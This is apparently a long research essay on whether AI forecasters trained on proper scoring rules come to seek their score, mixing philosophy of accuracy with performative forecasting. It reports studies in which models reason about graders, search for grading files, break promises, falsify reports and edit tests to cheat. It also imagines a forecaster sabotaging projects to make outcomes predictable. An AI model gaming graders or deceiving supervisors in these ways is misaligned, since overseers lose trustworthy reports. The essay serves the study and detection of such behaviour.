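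The two stages also train the model to predict different things. If newspapers report many resignations that never happen, a model pretrained to continue news stories will predict those reports too. Training on outcomes moves the target closer to what happens, but only as close as the resolver's record is. A model that predicts the resolver is therefore doing much the same kind of thing as it did in pretraining, but with a different record.

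The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning can also combine. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a model that has adopted the training objective as its own goal and one that only has knowledge of the objective. A language model can learn from its pretraining text what a Brier score is and how developers use it, without adopting a high score as a goal. Reinforcement learning then starts with a model that already has this knowledge, and may or may not give it that goal.

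## How can score-seeking be measured?

Accuracy on test questions doesn't show whether a forecaster seeks score or values accuracy, because with a proper score and a reliable resolver, both kinds of model report the same probabilities on every question. Comparing models trained on different proper scores doesn't help either. The five forecasters that Turtel and colleagues trained this way differed in calibration and in how well they ranked events, but all five scores have the same best report, so a perfect score-seeker would have forecast identically under each. The differences more likely arose because the scores reward the same sampled answers by different amounts, which changes what a model learns in a limited number of training steps.

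Researchers can also compare a model's reports with its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) asked language models how likely a patient was to have a condition, then asked the same models in a separate conversation to choose an action for that patient. If the action helps predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, the model used information that it left out of its report. The paper found such discrepancies, though only small ones in the strongest models. This test can catch a report that differs from the model's credence, but a score-seeker facing a proper score would pass it because it reports its credence.

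### What a model writes about its grader

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so we could search that text for mentions of a grader, meaning whatever scores the model's output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined such reasoning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They used checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one very clear case, they asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number but left a stray note in the prompt showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

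Most cases are harder to interpret. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%, so they sometimes aimed at the grader without saying so. (Another language model labelled the transcripts, and the researchers consider its labels noisy.)

A model can also reason about what its grader wants and then do something else. One late checkpoint worked out that the grader preferred double quotes in its code, then wondered whether the test was about loyalty to OpenAI's leadership, and used single quotes. More often, the model makes several guesses about what the test is for, and nobody can tell which one led to the answer. Different signs of reward-seeking also didn't always increase together. The late checkpoint searched for grading files more often than the early one, but it didn't write more often about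 trying to please a grader.

A forecaster's reasoning would be no easier to interpret. If the prompt mentions the scoring rule, as the one from Ye and colleagues does, the model might mention the rule only for that reason.

### Changing what the model believes

One way to measure score-seeking is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match. The simplest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, it worked on models they had instructed to please a particular party, but the results on ordinary models depended on details of the prompt. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another, but adding one line to the prompt made it lean slightly against the grader in both. A capable model may recognize the stated conflict as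 a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs by writing thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true, and training the model to predict this text. For example, they trained one copy of a model on 4,600 documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and 4,600 in which OpenAI's leadership prefers explicit loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then got ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention anyone's preference.

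The documents describe what people and graders prefer, but not how AI models behave. Anthropic had earlier trained models on documents in which a fictional Claude either often exploited its rewards or never did. A model trained on such documents might simply imitate the character.

The rival preference addresses a different problem, which arose in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using list comprehensions after learning that European law favoured them, because it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that aims only to please its users might adopt a style that graders like because it assumes users like it too. This explanation fails if the documents explicitly describe users as wanting the opposite.

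Let f be a style, such as list comprehensions, and let R be the share of answers that use it. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f).

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero, and one whose answers favoured the rival would have a negative gap.

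A model that already uses a style nearly all the time can increase its use by only a few percentage points, so Højmark and colleagues mostly compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), where R is the rate at which the model uses the style. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 98% counts as 1.69, but a rise from 46% to 54% counts as only 0.32.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the party it was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when the documents described a conflict between what the grader and users wanted.

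The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, because its training had worked least well and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The trained model still leaned more towards users than the original did on every set of tasks. The gap therefore seems more useful for detecting changes in a model than for determining whom it favours overall.

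The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately observed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat. The documents didn't mention either model's tricks, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to do what graders reward.

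### More training and a larger gap

Højmark and colleagues then compared four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, three coding styles and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 1,800 answers per set for each checkpoint and pair of parties. The average gap in the grader's favour over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. For each of the three, they estimated the probability of a real increase at 1.000, rounded to three decimal places. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less.

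That probability only accounts for chance variation in the answers. Each altered copy came from a single training run, and repeating the training with different documents might have given somewhat different results. The growth was also uneven, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank on one set of tasks, which combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often in its reasoning, which alone could have widened the gap. So the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.

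In a second experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
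| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so the margin of error is about 7 points for the early gap of 16 and 5 points for the late gap of 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where it was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

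The gap doesn't distinguish a model that seeks a high score for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### What carries over to forecasters

None of these models had trained on proper scores for forecasts. The o3 run covered general tasks, and Redwood's models trained on programming problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasters. A model that learns to work out what graders reward on other tasks could do the same when forecasting, although a forecaster has fewer ways than a programmer to exploit its grader.

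A forecaster may also tend towards score-seeking before it trains on any forecasts. Turtel and colleagues started from GPT-OSS-120B, whose unmodified version had a gap of 33 points. That figure concerns coding style, and the tendency might not appear in forecasts. But anyone who finds score-seeking in such a forecaster should also test the starting model before attributing the behavior to the forecast training.

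### A test for forecasters

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a model trained to forecast. The test described here is inferred from the mathematics of scoring rules and the design that Højmark and colleagues used.

A test for score-seeking needs a scoring rule under which the report with the highest expected score differs from the forecaster's credence. The linear score, which equals the probability assigned to the actual outcome, meets this requirement. Under it, a score-seeker with a credence of 0.7 would report 1, while a model that values accuracy or has a fixed reporting habit would still report 0.7. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score would not separate these models, because reporting one's credence is the best strategy under both.

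The linear score also distinguishes between these models on questions with more than two outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports these numbers and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

During the test, developers should change only what the forecaster believes about its score, without rewarding it with the linear score. Training on that score would push the forecaster's reports towards 0 or 1 whatever its motives, as it would push the entries in a simple table of adjustable numbers.

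Researchers could test for score-seeking by describing a linear score in the prompt, but a model might report a probability of 1 just to follow instructions, because it takes the rule as a sign of what the user wants. Developers often want models to adapt in this way. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should state in the prompt how confident a model must be before it answers.

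A report of 0.7 would be just as ambiguous, because many models hardly respond to incentives in a prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but this is poor evidence of honesty because they also ignored the penalty when deciding whether to answer.

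A model may also fail to work out which report has the highest expected payoff. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under different auditing rules. They nearly always followed the incentive when the menu listed each report's expected payoff, but did so much less often when they had to calculate the payoffs from the rule.

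Just announcing a proper score can change a model's performance. In an experiment from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged how likely another player's reports were to be truthful. Telling them that their judgments would be scored for accuracy, without showing them which reports were true, made most of them perform worse. A difference between scored and unscored prompts therefore isn't enough to show score-seeking.

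The contrastive design avoids these instructions by putting the scoring rule in training documents. One copy of the forecaster would learn that its grader pays the linear score while its developers want accurate probabilities. The other would learn that its grader pays the Brier score while its developers want forecasts as extreme as possible. Both would then get the same plain request for a probability. If the model's credence is 0.7, its reports would be:

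| Disposition | Grader pays linear score, developers want accuracy | Grader pays Brier score, developers want extremes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the score | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Follows its developers | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Values accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Has a fixed habit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A model that follows instructions would report its own probability in both cases, or do what its developers want if it takes their wishes as instructions. Neither behavior would produce a positive gap. Both copies also read about extreme forecasts equally often, so a general tendency to imitate such forecasts would cancel out when the copies are compared. When its credence is below 1/2, the score-seeker exaggerates towards 0, so the developers should compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the more likely outcome.

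The test also requires the developers to know the model's credence. They could use questions that state the chances, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns, or record the model's forecasts before it reads any documents. They could then use the model's separate decisions to check whether the documents changed its credence, as Yamin and colleagues do. For example, a model that reports a probability of 1 but still takes precautions against the other outcome probably hasn't become certain.

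The developers could run the test on the starting model and several checkpoints to see whether forecast training increases score-seeking. A gap of zero could still mean that the model hadn't learned the content of the documents, or hadn't inferred that an extreme report scores best under the linear rule. The developers could ask the model about both. They should also train another forecaster to seek its score, and confirm that the test detects the score-seeking.

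## How does reward for accuracy differ from preferences about the world?

A scoring rule grades a report together with an outcome. These are the Brier losses for two reports about rain:

| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The score gives a forecaster who wants a low loss no reason to prefer rain to sunshine. A high report followed by rain is as good for her as a low report followed by dry weather. If the chance of rain is fixed at 70%, she can choose only her report, and the best one is 0.7.

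A farmer who receives $100 whenever it rains prefers rain regardless of what anyone forecasts. The payment gives him no reason to report one probability of rain rather than another.

The two kinds of reward can also be added together. Suppose a forecaster receives the negative Brier score plus 5 points if it rains. Her expected total is

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + 5q.

The new term doesn't contain p, so she still does best by reporting q. The combined rule is strictly proper, even though anyone who wanted a high total would much prefer rain. Strict properness determines the best report for a given probability and is compatible with any preference between the outcomes. The Brier and logarithmic scores happen to have no such term.

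The extra 5 points would have no effect in training like that of Turtel and colleagues. If the event happened, every answer in the group would get the bonus, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. The algorithm only compares reports scored against the same outcome.

Once a forecaster has reported a probability of rain, she has a stake in the weather. If she reported 0.7, she loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she has a reason to hope for rain. If she had reported 0.3, she would have the same reason to hope for a dry day. Unlike the farmer's hope, hers depends on what she reported.

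### Coherent probabilities without preferred outcomes

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Exactly one will be true, so her total Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, her loss would be 0.50 either way. She can tell that the second pair is better without knowing anything about the weather. Philosophers say that the second pair accuracy-dominates the first.

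The same correction works for any two credences, a in an event and b in its negation, that don't add up to 1. Let e = a + b − 1 be the excess. Subtracting e/2 from each credence lowers the total loss by e²/2, whether or not the event happens. For 0.9 and 0.3, the excess is 0.2, and moving to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.08 if the event happens and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it doesn't.

Under a strictly proper score, someone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any others. No other set of credences can therefore score better whatever happens, because it would then also have the better expected score.

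Bruno de Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, credences are undominated exactly when they obey the laws of probability. James Joyce extended the result to a range of other accuracy measures in 1998, and Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous strictly proper score in 2009.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, imagine a forecaster named Bojan who assigns 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain because he finds the evidence patchy. Moving both to 0.5 would lower his average loss from 0.26 to 0.25, but it would also make his credence in whichever claim is false less accurate. The philosopher Selim Berker holds that a belief's benefits to other beliefs are irrelevant to whether it is a good one, and on that view Bojan can refuse the change. Joyce and Weatherson think he should make it. They suspect that Berker's principle would undermine every argument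 for credences that obey the laws of probability, since those arguments all concern a person's credences as a whole.

Unlike the accuracy argument, an older argument for the same laws involves betting money. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 and be certain to get back only $1. As Carr notes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, many philosophers find this argument inadequate because it gives her only a practical reason to change her credences.

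The difference is larger still with money pumps, which philosophers use to argue against circular preferences. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. She starts with a cherry and pays a cent to swap it for a banana, a cent to swap that for an apple, and a cent to swap that for a cherry. She has a cherry again and is three cents poorer. She loses money only because she already cares enough about fruit to pay for each swap. If she were indifferent between the three, she would keep her cherry and her money. So a money pump can give someone a reason to make her existing preferences consistent, but it can't create preferences where there are none.

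The accuracy argument gives a forecaster who cares about accuracy a reason to have consistent probabilities, even if she is indifferent to the weather. Training that lowers a model's Brier loss can likewise make the model's reported probabilities consistent. Such a model could give consistent probabilities for thousands of events without having consistent preferences about them, or any preferences at all.

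### Emily and the imps

Each argument so far assumes that the forecaster's credence doesn't affect the event. Hilary Greaves (2013) described a case where it does, which *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) reproduces. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. Emily knows all this. She has to settle on x and, for each of the other ten children, a credence that the child will come out.

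If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain of that too. Assuming that her credences about the ten match their chances, her expected Brier losses are:

| Credence in the child she sees | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Loss for the child she sees | Expected loss for the ten | Total |
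|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. Emily does best by denying what is in plain view. The number of children matters here. With four in the summerhouse the total would be exactly 1 whatever she believed, and with any more than four the denial wins.

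The probabilities are no longer fixed, so comparing scores now means comparing situations in which different things happen. If Emily wants to be accurate, she has a reason to change what the children do, even though she doesn't care whether they play. The children could have promised to stay indoors if she denied the child in front of her. She could then have been certain that they would stay indoors, and her loss would again have been 1.

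Most people find it irrational for Emily to take this bribe. Philosophers who think the norms of rational belief are good means to accuracy have to explain why she should refuse.

### Judging a belief and judging the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reply that Emily's belief and her act of adopting it have to meet different standards. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief, like the detective's record, is good to the extent that it fits the world, whereas an act is good to the extent that it changes the world in the way the agent wants.

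In the mathematics, the difference comes down to which probabilities Emily uses. To judge a set of credences as a state, she uses her current probabilities for what the children will do. To judge the act of adopting them, she uses the probabilities that would hold if she did adopt them. Starting from her honest credences, the expected losses are:

| | Honest credences | Denying the child |
|---|---|---|
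| Judged as a state | 2.5 | 6 |
| Judged as an act | 2.5 | 1 |

The expected penalty of 6 is the sum of 1 for being wrong about the child in view and an expected 0.5 for being certain about each of ten 50/50 outcomes. Emily's honest credences fit the world better as things stand, so she should keep them.

Emily is harder to criticize after she has taken the bribe, because she is then certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, so she expects her loss to be zero. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that she must defer to the known chances where her credences differ from them. The chance that there is a child in front of her is 1, so she should see that being certain of that child, and certain that the other ten will come out, would fit the world perfectly. She can't reach that state, because if she adopted it the ten would go back to tossing coins.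 Konek and Levinstein don't claim that this rule holds in general. It can go wrong if someone gains accuracy by holding false beliefs about the chances themselves.

Marxen objects, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, that the distinction doesn't explain why a person seeking accuracy should ignore the effects of her beliefs. He gives the example of a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The trader values a car for its market price, not for how it came to have that price, but he should obviously take into account that the new car will lose value as soon as he buys it. Similarly, even if a belief is good only because it is accurate, someone trying to acquire accurate beliefs should consider how acquiring them will affect their accuracy.

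Marxen's objection is good if norms of belief are supposed to be means to an end. It has less force if Konek and Levinstein are only describing what makes a belief good, as with the detective's record. Nobody would praise the detective for writing down "butter" and then slipping some into the man's basket. But they also accept that if Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best way to get it. Their reply gives a standard for judging beliefs, but an agent that values its own accuracy could still change the world to increase it.

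A 2022 blog post, *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, explains Emily's fault differently. It compares her with a man who owns a device that replaces one of his mistaken beliefs about fish with an expert's. The device must also change related beliefs to keep them consistent, and it may remove a few true ones, but using it still seems reasonable. Emily's trade seems worse because she would see a child and be certain that there was none. The post argues that this mismatch would be irrational even if her belief had no effect on the other children. If so, accuracy isn't the only thing that makes beliefs good. The Brier score can't reflect the mismatch because it depends only on the report and the outcome, not on what the forecaster saw.

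### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson accept that Emily should be as accurate as possible overall, but deny that taking the bribe achieves this. Greaves's calculation covers eleven propositions, one for each child. Emily's credences about these also commit her to credences about their combinations, such as "there is a child in front of me if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out". When she is honest, this combination has a 50% chance of being true and her credence in it is 50%. After the bribe, it is true but she is certain that it is false. Her accuracy improves on some other combinations, such as "the first two both come out", so measuring her overall accuracy requires counting them all.

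Each of the eleven children is either outside or not, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of the garden. An honest Emily rules out the half with no child in front of her and gives each of the rest a credence of 1/1,024. Her squared errors over all 2,048 descriptions add up to a loss of just under 1. After the bribe, she is certain of one false description, in which the summerhouse children come out and no child is in front of her. Believing it adds 1 to her loss, and rejecting the true description adds another 1. Her total of 2 is the highest loss possible for credences that obey the laws of probability.

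This result holds for any number of children, and Joyce and Weatherson prove a version of it for a wide class of proper scores. No bribe of this form is large enough, because anyone who becomes certain of a false complete description gets the worst possible score.

They also have a reason for counting combinations that doesn't involve imps. Suppose Ankita expects one storm next week, with a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of arriving on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we grade each day separately by squared error, Ankita's total penalty is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 and Bojan's is only 1, even though Ankita was the one who correctly predicted a storm that week.

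But Joyce and Weatherson admit that this argument doesn't rule out smaller bribes. Suppose a forecaster knows that one event has a 90% chance and another has a 50% chance. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second will become certain. Her expected loss on the two events falls from 0.34 to about 0.09. If the events are independent, her expected loss also falls when all four complete descriptions are counted, from 0.59 to about 0.18. Joyce and Weatherson leave this case open, but suggest that one might resist it by distinguishing credences that are accurate from credences that cause accuracy, which is close to Konek and Levinstein's reply.

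Their argument also gives little protection in practice, because the people who score forecasts choose which propositions to count. Joyce and Weatherson mention that meteorologists commonly grade each day's rain separately, and the developers in earlier sections graded models on lists of questions. A forecaster graded on Greaves's eleven propositions would still score better by taking the bribe. Adding the missing combinations would remove this particular incentive, but eleven children give 2,048 complete descriptions, and each extra child doubles that number.

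### Does rational belief aim at accuracy?

Carr draws a more radical conclusion from cases like Emily's. In her main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. If your credence is p, your expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. You can therefore be sure of perfect accuracy only if you become certain that you will succeed or certain that you will fail. But the teacher's information doesn't favour success over failure, so Carr thinks a credence of 0.5 should at least be permissible.

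She argues that philosophers have been using two different rules under one name. The first evaluates a credence by how accurate you would be if you held it, and in the handstand case it allows only credences of 0 and 1. The second holds the facts fixed and compares every possible credence with them, including credences nobody would hold if those were the facts. The usual proofs that accuracy requires us to follow the laws of probability depend on the second rule.

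Another of her examples shows how far the two rules can diverge. The handstand will succeed if your credence in success is 0.5 or less, and fail otherwise. The philosopher Michael Caie had used cases like this to argue that rational credences can violate the laws of probability. Suppose you give success a credence of 0.5 and failure a credence of 0. You succeed, and your total loss is 0.25. If your two credences add up to 1, your loss can't be lower than 0.50. With the outcome held fixed, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would have improved your score whether you succeeded or failed. But if you had actually held those credences, you would have failed, with a loss of 1.125.

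Carr sees this as a dilemma. If we judge credences by how accurate they would be if someone held them, we can keep the idea that belief aims at truth, but we must give up the laws of probability in some cases. We can keep those laws if we hold the facts fixed, but then we can no longer defend them as a way of getting closer to the truth. Carr prefers to keep the laws. She concludes that rationality doesn't require us to aim at accurate beliefs, and that the rule that holds the facts fixed still needs a justification.

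Konek and Levinstein could answer that holding the facts fixed is just how we check whether a belief fits the world. Carr doubts that this makes sense, since a belief that nobody holds in a given situation has no accuracy there as anyone's belief. Training on past events does at least give her second rule a concrete use, because an algorithm can hold a recorded outcome fixed and find which of several reports is closest to it. This explains how a model can come to give consistent probabilities without aiming at accuracy. It doesn't meet Carr's demand for a reason for a thinker to follow the rule, because an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters doesn't give the model a reason.

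Marxen reports that Richard Pettigrew argues we might distrust our intuitions about mind-reading children and infallible yoga teachers because the cases are so strange. People normally judge a belief by checking whether it fits the evidence, and he thinks this shortcut fails only in the rare cases where beliefs affect their own accuracy. On his view, Emily should take the bribe.

But such cases can also be ordinary. Marxen describes a student, Sony, who has to do unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. If he becomes confident that he will do badly, he won't be able to face the preparation and will do badly. He knows from his past behaviour that he has a 50% chance of avoiding this pessimism, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly, with an expected loss of 0.25. If he were certain of failure, his expected loss would be close to zero. It is hard to believe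 that rationality requires Sony to despair, and his situation is common enough that Pettigrew can't easily dismiss this intuition.

### When accuracy leads to a preference about the world

These philosophers disagree about what Emily and Sony should believe, but they are mostly not disagreeing about what would make them more accurate. An agent that cares about its accuracy may have a reason to change events, whether or not we call the resulting beliefs rational. For this to happen, three conditions have to hold:

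- **The system values its score.** The table of adjustable numbers that Bereket and Leskovec trained had a score but didn't want anything. A model that forecasts by a learned procedure may not want a good score either. Even a forecaster that values accuracy might only want to describe the world as it finds it, like Anscombe's detective.
- **It has actions that affect events.** A weather forecaster can want a good score as much as she likes, but she can't make it rain. Publishing a report counts as an action if people respond to it, and so does holding a belief if the children in the summerhouse can read minds.
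- **It chooses those actions for that effect.** Suppose an economist's recession forecasts frighten investors and make recessions more likely. If she picks each number by looking only at the data, her forecasts affect the economy without expressing any preference about it.

When all three conditions hold, the forecaster has an unusual preference: it wants the outcome to be predictable but doesn't care which outcome occurs. Suppose an employee forecasts whether a project will finish on time, cares only about her Brier score, and can also influence the project. She thinks it has a 50% chance, so an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.25. If she helps, the chance rises to 90%. If she hides the project files, it falls to 10%. In either case, she can report the new probability and reduce her expected loss to 0.09. She therefore has no preference between helping and sabotage, and will choose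 whichever is easier.

This indifference comes from the symmetry of the Brier score, which doesn't change if we swap an event with its opposite and p with 1 − p. The logarithmic score also has this symmetry. For both scores, the bowl-shaped function G from the first section is equally high at its two ends. An honest forecaster therefore prefers predictable events to unpredictable ones but has no preference between an event and its opposite.

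She may still push events in a consistent direction. If the project starts with a 70% chance, moving it to 90% and moving it to 10% improve her expected score equally, by 0.12. She will help if the smaller change takes less effort. For the same reason, she would sabotage a project that starts at 30%. An outsider who saw her help with ten promising projects might think she wanted projects to succeed, and would find out otherwise only when she worked on an unpromising one.

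With an asymmetric score, she can prefer one outcome even without this difference in effort. An example is Beta(2,8), the score emphasizing low thresholds in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. If a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, an honest forecast has an expected penalty almost three times as large for an event with a 20% chance as for one with an 80% chance. Someone who wanted a good score and could move an event's chance from 50% to either figure would choose 80%. A bonus for rain, like the 5 points at the start of this section, could produce a much stronger preference.

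A preference that comes from the score also disappears when the score no longer depends on the event. If the company cancelled the forecast, the employee would lose her reason to influence the project, while a colleague who wanted it to succeed would keep helping. The preference is also limited in size. Making the outcome of a single event certain can reduce an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss by at most 0.25, so anything she cares about more than that could outweigh it. Emily's gain of 1.5 was larger because one change in her belief affected ten events at once.

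### Gathering evidence

Gathering information is an intermediate case between reporting a probability and changing an event. If the forecaster in the first section wants a good score, she has reason to look at the radar image before reporting on rain, and to want the radar to work. Wanting the radar to work is a preference about the world, but it concerns her access to information, and she doesn't care whether the image shows rain.

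Looking at the image also doesn't change her credence on average. She started at 0.7 and expected the image to move her to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or to 0.2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 0.7. The employee who helps with a project, by contrast, raises the average.

This difference isn't a complete test for influence, though. Suppose the employee thinks a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time. She secretly draws a random number and uses it to decide what to do: with probability 0.7 she ensures that the project finishes on time, and with probability 0.3 she ruins it. Before the draw, she still expects her later credence to average 0.7. After it, she knows what will happen and can report 1 or 0 with no loss. Judging by her forecasts alone, she could just as well have found a perfect source of information. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to ask whether the project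 would have gone the same way without her interference.

Some ways of gathering evidence also affect the event being forecast. A forecaster predicting whether a bank will fail might call its largest depositors to ask if they plan to withdraw their money. She meets the third condition if she calls because a panic would make the failure easy to predict, but not if she calls only to learn their plans, even if her questions start a run on the bank.

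## What does a scoring rule reward when the forecast affects the outcome?

In the 1960s Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers began to plan around this trend, now called Moore's Law, because they expected any company that fell behind it to lose to rivals. Moore later described the trend as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the example to argue that forecasts of advanced AI also shape what they predict, since optimistic ones attract money and talent. Forecasts made by AI can also affect outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's prediction of a recession could discourage investors and harm the economy.

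A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event, much as Emily's beliefs changed what the children in the summerhouse did. Let f(p) be the event's probability after the forecaster announces p. In the proof that honesty minimizes the expected Brier loss, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the forecaster could change only the first term, because her credence q didn't depend on her report p. When the forecast is performative, q is f(p), so she can change both terms.

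### Fixed points

A fixed point is a report p that equals the event's probability once p has been reported, so f(p) = p. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, gives an example that uses profits instead of probabilities. Once a forecast is public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 will make 7.8 if the forecast is 6, and 8.88 if the forecast is 7.8. The fixed point is 10.5, the only forecast that equals the resulting profit.

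Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a forecaster who reports one still believes it after announcing it. Readers can also rely on such a report. If p and f(p) could be far apart, readers would learn little about the real chance from a report of 70%.

If small changes in the report cause only small changes in the event's probability, at least one fixed point exists. There is exactly one if the probability never changes by more than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the report. If the probability jumps suddenly, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified example, many cases occur if and only if there is no distancing, so every possible forecast is wrong. The forecast with the best Brier score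 is exactly 50%, which makes the cases certain.

### A report of 90% for an 82% chance

Suppose a well-known analyst forecasts whether a company will raise the money it needs. Investors read her forecast, and a higher number makes them more willing to invest:

f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p.

Each extra percentage point in her report raises the company's real chance by a fifth of a point. The only fixed point is 0.80, since 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.80. Her expected Brier loss is the same sum as in the first section, with f(p) in place of q:

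f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate her report is. For various reports they come out as follows:

| Report | Chance after the report | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.172 | 0.006 | 0.178 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
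| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.134 | 0.026 | 0.160 |

The expected score is 0.64 − 1.08p + 0.6p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.90. The analyst does best by reporting 90%, even though she knows that the chance of success will then be 82%. Reporting 100% would give her the same expected score as the honest report.

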